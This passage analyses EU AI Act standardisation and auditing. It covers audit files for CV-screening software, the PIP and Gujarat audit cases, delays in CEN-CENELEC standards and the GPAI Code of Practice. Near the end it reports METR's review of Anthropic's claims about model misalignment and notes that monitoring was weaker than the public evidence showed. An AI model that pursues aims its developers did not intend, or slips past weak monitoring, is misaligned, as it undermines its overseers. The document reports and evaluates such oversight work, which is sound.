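Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI went further. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Courts were to presume such care if a company had fulfilled the act's specific duties, which for deployers included an impact assessment. The act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging a deployer's risk programme. A company that found and cured a violation could also defend itself by showing that it complied with either. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to the end of June 2026 and continued to debate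 its content, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to design such a rule than as a guide to companies' current duties in Colorado.

European law gives companies credit for following specific clauses that officials have compared with specific legal requirements, while the American provisions give credit for following a whole framework, which nobody has to compare with the statute in advance. The American approach is quicker and lets a company use the same management system in several states, but it also lets a company point to good general procedures when the complaint is about one bad product. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, while Colorado's legislators named it in their act, so the same certificate could have helped a company a good deal under Colorado law but very little under European law.

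### A file for the CV-screening tool

The table shows what the CV company and the city council might put on file, and how an auditor would check it. The auditor could be an employee of the company or someone hired by a customer.

| Legal item | Relevant standard | Document | What an auditor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | JTC 21's draft on risk management | A risk record that names people with career breaks | Pick one risk and look for the measure, the test and the person responsible |
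| Data (Article 10) | ISO/IEC 5259 series, ISO/IEC TS 12791 | A description of where the CVs came from and how many contain a career break | Recount the breaks in a sample |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | EN 18286, only for having the file ready on time | The file with its nine points | Compare its date and version number with those of the release |
| Logs (Article 12) | A European standard the Commission has requested | A record of each ranking and the software version | Ask for the log of one real application |
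| Accuracy (Article 15) | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | A signed test report | Recalculate the error rates from the raw results |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Procedures for testing and release | Check whether staff followed them for recent versions |
| Declaration (Article 47) | None needed, because the Act fixes the contents | The signed declaration | Check that it covers the version on sale |
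| Council's rights assessment (Article 27) | ISO/IEC 42005, as guidance | The Commission's questionnaire | Compare the groups it names with those in the provider's instructions |
| Council's data protection assessment (GDPR Article 35) | ISO/IEC 29134, guidance on privacy assessments | The assessment | Look for applicants' views, or a reason for not asking |

An auditor learns most by following one problem through the whole file. Suppose a company records the risk that its hiring software may mark down people with career breaks, and sets a limit of five percentage points on the difference in wrongful rejection rates. It tests the software on 4,000 old applications from people recruiters had judged qualified. The software wrongly rejects 88 of the 400 applicants with a break (22%) and 432 of the other 3,600 (12%). The company retrains it, and wrongful rejections fall to 60 (15%) among applicants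 with a break and stay the same among the others. The gap is now three points, and the company signs the report.

The auditor first checks that the company set its limit before the test, because Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined" measures and thresholds. The auditor then recalculates the two rates and confirms that the tested version is the one on sale. With only 400 people in the smaller group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost seven points, so the result does not prove that the software is within the limit. An auditor who only checks that each document exists would find nothing wrong, but a careful one would ask for a larger sample.

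The same problem should also appear in the council's papers. Article 13 requires the provider to tell customers about known circumstances that may lead to risks to people's rights, and the council must take this information into account. If the instructions mention career breaks and the council's assessment does not, whoever filled in the questionnaire probably did not read the instructions.

To compare ethnic groups, the company may need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, allows this only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. The company has to record why it needed the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects applicants, but it means that nobody, including an auditor, can rerun the test a year later. The signed report then becomes the main evidence, so a standard that specified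 exactly what it must contain would be especially valuable here.

### Form-filling or comparable evidence?

Critics of templates worry that people answer the questions in front of them and stop thinking. The rules on reuse increase this risk. If 200 councils buy the same CV software, the provider could write one assessment and all 200 could rely on it, even though one council recruits lifeguards and another recruits social workers. EDRi sees a similar danger that cross-references to data protection assessments could become a shortcut, narrowing the rights assessment to data-protection risks. A council might then cover CV retention in detail but write little about which applicants the software rejects.

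The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data-protection officers, shows how hard it is to combine the two assessments. It is 64 pages long and covers many topics, including the legal basis for using personal data, consent, storage, accuracy, and the rights of access and erasure. It also has a heading for the opinions of the people concerned, which Article 27 does not include. A well-staffed city could learn a lot from completing the template, but the number of boxes would encourage copying in a village with one part-time data-protection officer.

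Software can make the work easier. The Catalan data-protection authority has released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The Commission also plans to turn its questionnaire into an online tool. These tools will stop people from leaving a question blank, but they cannot check whether the council has looked at the rejected applications before it rates the risk of discrimination as low.

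Supporters reply that nobody can compare the files without a common format. If an authority receives 300 completed questionnaires instead of 300 essays, it doesn't have to read every file to find the councils that use the same software and ask why only two of them mentioned disabled applicants. FRA, the EU's rights agency, also argues that assessing risks to rights gives businesses legal certainty. That claim is too strong for Article 27, because no standard creates a presumption of conformity with it, but companies still benefit from knowing which questions to expect.

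New York's bias audits offer some evidence for both sides. Using a common ratio did not make auditors careful, since many of them published impossible values. But it did help Gerchick and colleagues catch the mistakes, because an impossible number is easier to spot than an error in a vague paragraph.

The researchers could do this only because New York requires employers to publish the results. Under Article 27, the full questionnaire goes to an authority, and the public sees at most a summary, which only public bodies have to provide. The benefit of comparable files will therefore depend on whether market surveillance authorities have the staff to compare them, and on how the Commission words its questions. Any provider can answer yes to "Have you considered discrimination?" It is harder to say which groups were tested, how many people were in each and how many the software wrongly rejected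 without having done the testing. A standard can define these counts so that they mean the same in every file.

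## Do audits against a standard find real failures?

Comparable files are useful only if auditors look for problems in them and report what they find. If audits work, certified companies should have fewer failures than they would have had otherwise, and auditors should report faults even when the client doesn't want them to. There is little direct evidence from AI on either point, so the best evidence comes from older fields, especially factory pollution and medical devices.

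### Early evidence from AI

More than half of New York's published bias audits contained an impossible number, a mistake that readers could see. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines errors that readers cannot see, in audits that check whether a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI models) measures what it is supposed to measure. In these audits, the auditor changes the test slightly and checks whether the results hold.

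Li and colleagues ran such audits on two models and five benchmarks. They demonstrated five kinds of technical error that can produce a conclusion but can't be detected from the reported figures. When they applied a six-point check to their own results, none was strong enough to count as confirmation. One small case study can't show how often other auditors make these errors, but it is a good reason for a standard to require the auditor's code and settings as well as the score.

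A company might also use one AI system to audit another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that the two may share components and therefore fail together. If the company's own tests and the AI auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults escape both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%.

### Do certified companies do better?

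ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is much older than ISO/IEC 42001, so researchers have had time to follow the companies that adopted it. According to UKAS's *The economic value of accredited management systems certification report* (2026), revenue tends to rise around the time a firm adopts the standard. Firms that stay certified also generally outperform those that let their certification lapse or never had it. UKAS is Britain's accreditation body and stands to benefit from favourable findings, but it warns that these comparisons do not show cause and effect.

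Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones can mislead, because better companies may be more likely to choose certification. Suppose certified companies have two serious product failures a year and uncertified ones have five. If the certified companies already had only two before their first audit, certification changed nothing. To account for this, researchers match each certified company with a similar uncertified one, or compare changes over time. If certified companies went from four failures a year to two while similar uncertified ones went from five to four, the best estimate is that certification prevented one failure a year, since the uncertified companies also improved by one.

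In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel used matching to compare nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than similar companies that did not. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. It may miss, for example, that one company had more careful managers all along.

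Even a real effect on company survival would be weak evidence about AI. A manufacturer that ships faulty parts loses customers, so better quality can increase its revenue. The people whom CV-ranking software wrongly rejects are not customers of the company that sells it, and they usually never learn what happened. That company could grow for years while its software marks down people with career breaks.

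Environmental certification is a closer comparison, because pollution also harms outsiders. *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* repeats ISO's statement that a certified company minimises its harmful effects on the environment, but this is ISO's description of its own standard rather than a measurement of emissions.

A company can also hold a certificate without following the certified practices, by showing the auditor one set of routines and using another in daily work. The maker of the PIP breast implants did this for about ten years.

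### The assessor that never tested an implant

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer that sold breast implants worldwide. EU law required a notified body to assess its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that around 2000, PIP's managers began to fill some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. The managers kept the silicone purchases out of the books and falsified invoices. By 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, and a woman could find out which gel hers contained only by having them removed.

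TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The scandal broke after the French regulator inspected the company in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the implants had been rupturing unusually often.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do under the medical devices directive then in force. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to act "with all due diligence", and if it had evidence that a device might break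 the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

The duty to follow up evidence is weak if the assessor has no duty to look for evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think a certification body is very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's through announced visits alone.

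National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been careful enough. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In February 2021 a French appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought the company should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of authorised gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. Another French appeal court had ruled the other way a month earlier. TÜV Rheinland denied all responsibility in May 2021 (Euronews).

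French judges have since moved towards a stricter view. In 2024 France's top court held that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). In the criminal case, the same court recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud (Citeline, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*). Both findings can hold, because a client can deceive an assessor that also failed to check enough.

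The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made the missing checks mandatory. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and take samples of the certified product. They must also compare the quantity of raw material with the number of finished products. The regulation sets stricter rules on their independence and staff, and requires member states to supervise them more closely. It still contains no rules on notified bodies' liability to patients.

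AI assessors could copy most of these checks. An auditor could test the version that customers are using that day instead of the one the CV company provides. The auditor could also compare the number of software releases with the number of test reports, which would be the equivalent of weighing the gel. Records the company does not control would be better still. If PIP's forged invoices made the quantities look right, an assessor who read only PIP's files might have missed the fraud, but the gel supplier's sales records could have exposed it. Similarly, an AI auditor could ask a cloud provider how many training runs it billed.

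The comparison is limited because a laboratory can identify industrial silicone with certainty, while test methods for AI are often too weak to show a fault that clearly. Also, most providers of high-risk AI systems can assess themselves, so stricter duties for notified bodies would not affect them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

PIP chose and paid its own assessor, as most certified companies do. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, but a single scandal cannot show how much that incentive affects audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the western Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

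Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each audit team needed members with degrees in four relevant subjects and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anybody checked the readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

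The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced "back-checks", in which they repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
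4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The first two rows of the table cover particles from boiler chimneys, and the last row covers all the pollutants.

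| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of the particle readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

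The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

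The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%. An honest report was therefore most likely to bring severe penalties for the dirtiest factories, which also cleaned up the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without checks, for example, would let an auditor pocket the money and carry on as before.

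AI auditing has a similar commercial structure. *Who Audits Whom* notes that the audited party pays for most independent audits of algorithms, and Duflo and colleagues list environmental certification under ISO 14001 among the markets with the same conflict of interest. Auditors in these markets are therefore also tempted to please the client, though the temptation may not be as strong. A large certification body with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false report than a small firm that sells cheap pollution audits.

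Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, both teams used the same measuring methods and the law set the limits. If a second team tests CV software and gets a different error rate, the first auditor may have been dishonest, the company may have updated the software, or the teams may have chosen different test data. A back-check would be meaningful only if the company kept an exact copy of the version the first auditor tested and a standard specified the test and the acceptable difference between the two results.

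### What a standard can repair

Standards can address several of the weaknesses in these cases. They can require auditors to be competent and forbid them to advise their clients, as ISO/IEC 42006 already does. They can also specify which records and software an auditor must be able to examine, and require unannounced visits and repeat tests. Such requirements would have given TÜV Rheinland a much better chance of discovering the fraud.

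The Gujarat audits show that rules on competence and rotation are not enough. The auditors had the right degrees, had to change clients regularly and risked losing their licences, yet they still filed false reports. They had little reason to be honest as long as factories could hire a more lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

A standard can't easily change who pays auditors. It can require them to disclose their fees, but it can't fund a central pool or make companies accept auditors they did not choose. A legislator, a regulator or a group of large customers would have to do that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI developers, calls for urgent work to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people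 who move between industry and auditing.

A standard also can't ensure enforcement. A certification body can withdraw a certificate, but only a public authority can fine a company or take its product off the market. If authorities ignore AI audit reports, even honest auditors may not change much. Gujarat's regulator was already closing factories and cutting off their electricity before the experiment, so the results might be weaker where penalties are rare.

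Successful reforms can also be hard to carry out in full. Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not introduce random assignment and fixed fees until January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Four years later, it had not introduced the on-site back-checks. Officials were reading the audit reports instead, which is unlikely to expose a plausible but invented number. Two other Indian states considered the model and kept their old rules, under which factories certify their own compliance.

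### A trial for AI auditors

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment with makers of CV-ranking software. An independent laboratory would first test every product for a few serious faults, such as a penalty for career breaks, and keep the results sealed. Half the companies, chosen at random, would hire and pay their own auditors. The others would each get a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. The laboratory would repeat one in five of these auditors' tests on a stored copy of the software. All the auditors would use the same standard, so any difference between the groups would come from how the audits were organised.

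The researchers would then count how many of the faults found by the laboratory appeared in the audit reports. If auditors reported 40% of them under the usual arrangement and 70% under the new one, a trial with about 40 faulty products in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of all products had a serious fault, the trial would need about 160 companies. Once the trial was over, the laboratory would have to tell the companies about any faults the auditors had missed.

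A second trial could test whether certification itself helps. Researchers would find companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but do not have one, pay for half of them to get it, and ask the rest to wait. After a year or two, the laboratory would compare the error rates of both groups' products. Because every company had wanted the certificate, the result could not simply reflect better companies choosing certification. Public records are a poor substitute for such a trial. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), from a little-known publisher, reports that the relevant national register does not record the world's first accreditation for the standard.

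In both trials, the laboratory should retest the products a year after the audits. If independently paid auditors reported more faults but companies did not fix them, the remaining problem would be enforcement, which a stricter auditing standard would not solve.

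## Can consensus standards arrive in time?

Auditors can check a system against a standard only once the standard exists. The Commission first asked for European standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and most are still unfinished.

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. Legislators later decided that most of the high-risk requirements would apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had fifteen months to put the standards into practice. The two bodies missed the April deadline and the next one, in August 2025. In October 2025 they aimed for the last quarter of 2026, which they will also miss for most of the standards. CEN-CENELEC itself used the words "long-overdue" in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

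At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but too few committee members had both the skill and the time to write, say, a test for dataset quality. The group working on datasets was still asking for contributions.

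Seeking consensus takes time. In late 2025 the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider particular points. To save time, it had set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks that might have made the standard more concrete.

JTC 21 is not slow compared with other committees. The Commission says a standard takes six years to develop on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). At that pace, a standard requested in May 2023 would be finished in 2029. EN 18286, on quality management, took a little over three years from the first request to publication. The original timetable therefore depended on JTC 21 working much faster than European committees usually do.

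### The shortcuts of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the standards programme, intervened twice in autumn 2025. On 30 September they froze new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted two "exceptional" measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes:

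1. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.
2. If the national members approved a draft in the enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

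ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups raised concerns and that the chair drew up an implementation plan to take them into account. Members could reasonably worry about consensus, because a working group has less influence over a text it receives almost finished than over one it writes. Skipping the Formal Vote also limits what a comment can achieve. For example, an organisation of disabled jobseekers might first see the draft on bias during the public enquiry and point out that the test leaves out disability. If the vote is positive and the committee uses the shortcut, the first edition will still contain the gap, and companies can rely on that edition once the Commission cites it.

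The boards replied that they had to balance speed with inclusiveness, and that the standards were urgently needed for the law. They said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. National bodies can still reject a bad draft in the enquiry vote. But without a second vote, a national body that supports most of a draft has to choose between accepting its faults for now and delaying the whole standard.

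The working group for EN 18286 agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard exactly a year later. Using the second measure to publish the standard straight after the enquiry closed in January, instead of waiting for the Formal Vote in June, would have saved at most 20 weeks. Agreeing on the text had taken about 29 months from the first request, so faster drafting could save far more. The committee held a Formal Vote even though the boards had already allowed it to skip one, so it does not always use the shortcut.

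Neither measure helps if the Commission finds a draft inadequate. In autumn 2025 it reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements needed for the standard to give a presumption of conformity. The experts began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission has since said it will assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. This should prevent the committee from publishing standards that the Commission refuses to cite, but it adds another stage at which a draft can be held up.

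### Where each standard stands

The table compares the plans from the Copenhagen meeting with the most recent positions, most of which come from Portail Qualité's July 2026 list.

| Subject | Plan in November 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Cited on 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finished draft by mid-December 2025 | Sent to enquiry in May |
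| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with transparency and human oversight | Sent to enquiry on 28 May |
| Transparency and human oversight | In the same document as logging | Now prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3, in development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness (originally prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Separate projects, begun on 4 August |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | Working drafts around the turn of the year | In development in July |
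| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | New draft by Christmas, comments resolved by the end of January 2026 | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development in July |

The committee fell months behind this plan within half a year, even though the boards had just adopted measures to speed it up. According to iTeh Standards, the draft on logging reached its enquiry more than fifteen months after its official due date of 12 February 2025. The iTeh catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission takes about three months from adoption to citation, as it did for EN 18286, companies could rely on the logging standard from around the start of September 2027, three months before the requirements for CV-ranking software apply.

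The drafts also depend on one another. The logging draft makes parts of three other documents binding on anyone who follows it: EN 18286, an international standard on logging, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A company can't fully apply the logging standard until it has the risk management standard, because it needs to know which hazardous situations its logs should help explain. A delay to one document can therefore delay several others.

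Companies and applicants are waiting for the logging standard. The draft requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its origin, even if that takes longer than the Act's six-month minimum. If the standard treats a lost job opportunity as irreversible, a rejected applicant who discovers a problem late would be much more likely to find the record.

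Accuracy and robustness are the most worrying subjects on the list. At the pace of EN 18286, the experts would have had to agree on those texts by 2 December 2026 for the Commission to cite them a year later. Skipping the Formal Vote could extend that deadline to late April 2027, less than nine months after the two projects began. That date is conceivable because the experts can reuse material from the earlier joint draft, but faster voting cannot solve the problem of immature test methods.

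The Commission's current request expires on 28 February 2027. On the current schedule, the committee will finish many of the standards after that date, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until companies had standards or other support. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, depending on the type of system, with a latest date for each type. Companies would have had time to use each standard, but they would not have known when the law would apply. The proposal would also have given private standards bodies considerable influence over when the law took effect.

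The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and kept the latest dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

The European Union said in the preamble that it moved the dates mainly because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were many national authorities. Applying the duties anyway would have raised companies' costs and led countries to read the same rules differently. The legislators did not make the new dates conditional on standards, so the requirements will apply even if the committee misses its next deadlines too.

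The Commission should also publish guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring AI systems after they are sold, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The CV company may get the second document only three months before its duties begin.

### Was it right to wait?

The case for waiting is strongest for small firms. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the language-model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how companies, especially start-ups and small firms, were dealing with the planned standards. The researchers believe efficient compliance with the Act depends on harmonised standards. In-depth interviews are a good way to learn where companies expect difficulties, but a sample of 23 "leading" organisations is too small and selective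 to establish how common those difficulties are. Firms that cannot afford a compliance department may be worse off than the sample suggests.

Applying standards costs a small firm proportionally more and takes it longer. Suppose one engineer needs six months to put a standard into practice. That is 5% of a year's work for a firm with ten employees and 0.05% for a company with 1,000. If there are eight standards and the small firm can spare two engineers, it needs two years to apply them all. The large company can assign eight engineers and finish in six months. If all the standards appeared in September 2027, the large company would finish around March 2028 and the small one around September 2029, both after the December 2027 deadline.

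The main argument against waiting is that the Act does not require companies to use standards. A company that sells CV-screening software can test it by its own method now and switch to the harmonised one when it appears. Waiting would save the company from paying for two methods, but it would leave rejected applicants less protected in the meantime. Discrimination law and the GDPR still protect them, although neither requires the provider to keep the full technical documentation.

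The postponement also leaves more old software outside the rules, because a system on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so it extends to later sales to new customers. If the CV company sells one copy of version 5 to a bank in November 2027, it can sell the same version to another bank in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The exemption may also discourage companies from redesigning biased software, because a significant redesign would bring it under the law.

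Waiting made more sense for biometric companies than for the CV company, because only the biometric companies need either harmonised standards or a notified body, and both were scarce in 2026. Legislators could have postponed the requirements that depend on unsettled tests, such as robustness, and kept the original date for simpler duties such as logging, recording risks and writing the technical documentation. This would have complicated the timetable, but it would have given authorities and applicants some evidence to work with from August 2026.

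### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, received no similar postponement. Their duties began in August 2025, when no harmonised standard covered those duties. The AI Act provided a temporary substitute, a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. They finished in July 2025, a little over nine months after their first meeting. The code has three chapters, on documentation, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk").

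A company can rely on the code of practice to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard appears. The code has less legal force than a standard, because codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Union confirmed in 2026. The Commission can still ask whether a signatory's measures are enough. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

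Commitment 8 of the safety chapter shows the advantages and weaknesses of writing rules quickly. It requires a developer to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The developer must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. An auditor could check that the developer has named people and set budgets, but would struggle to judge whether the resources are enough.

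In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed how to interpret this commitment. It found that the allocation of responsibilities needed the most clarification and provided a detailed checklist. The code therefore had some of the vagueness that critics find in standards. But companies had a text to work with in the meantime, and the checklist could add detail without a vote by more than 30 countries.

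Despite the lack of a standard, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Zero drafts and outside reviews

In 2025 NIST, the US measurement agency, began a pilot project to shorten the first stage of standard-setting by writing what it calls "zero drafts". NIST staff choose a subject, such as how to document a dataset or test an AI system, and publish an outline for anyone to comment on. They then develop the outline into a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body, where national members or other participants can amend and vote on it as usual.

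A zero draft gives a committee with too few skilled writers a text to start from, which addresses the problem that Commission officials described in Copenhagen. But ISO's default ballots and comment round would still take 38 weeks, and the members might reopen every question that NIST thought it had settled. A zero draft also has no legal effect. Whoever writes the first version has a lot of influence over the structure and terms. People who think that companies dominate committees may therefore welcome a public agency in that role, though other countries may be less happy that the agency is American.

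An outside review can be faster still because the reviewer does not need a finished standard. On 20 October 2026, METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

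METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR asked whether a particular safety argument was convincing, so its review doesn't contradict Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which concerns the company's management system. METR's question is more useful to somebody worried about a dangerous model. But METR worked without an agreed list of criteria, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different verdict on the same evidence. A developer can also usually decide whether to invite such a review and what to show the reviewer.

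### Speed, openness and legal effect

| | Time needed | Openness | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (EN 18286) | About 41 months from first request to citation | Public enquiry on one draft, confidential meetings, free access after citation | Presumption of conformity for the parts it covers |
| Code of Practice | A little over nine months of drafting | Successive drafts and the final text free online | Companies can rely on it for now, without a presumption |
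| NIST zero draft | Shortens drafting, but the standards body's process follows | Anyone can comment on the published text | None |
| METR's review | About three months after the date of the claim it assessed | Published verdict, with some of the evidence withheld | None |

The figures are not directly comparable, because a committee that writes a standard has to satisfy companies, governments and other groups in many countries, while METR had to convince itself about one part of one company's report. The code's drafters also had an easier task than JTC 21, since they could describe aims and leave many of the methods to the companies. Still, the code was drafted faster than EN 18286, and outsiders could follow the process more easily, so working quickly does not require secrecy.

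The Commission now wants to bring some of that speed into the formal system. Its October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would set clearer deadlines and allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. Under certain conditions, the Commission could also use technical specifications from outside the official bodies, and other organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average development time from six years to four, EUbusiness reports. At that pace, a committee that received a request in May 2023 would finish in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's original date. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late for the first AI standards.

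The second editions will provide the best evidence on whether the October 2025 shortcuts were justified. Researchers could count how many of the postponed comments led the committee to change a requirement. If 10 of 500 did, the Formal Vote was probably not worth waiting for, but if 150 did, companies will have spent years relying on a first edition that the committee itself considered faulty. Researchers should also check how serious the changes were, because one missing test for disability bias could matter more than a hundred corrections to definitions.

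For general-purpose models, researchers could record after each serious incident whether the code, a standard or an outside review had already described the weakness, and how many months passed before somebody changed the relevant rule and developers followed it. Formal standards would be worth the wait if they prevented failures that the code missed, or if their legal effect made companies follow them more reliably. If the same weaknesses kept appearing in the code and in outside reviews years before they appeared in standards, the Commission would have good reason to use standards mainly for methods that have stopped changing.
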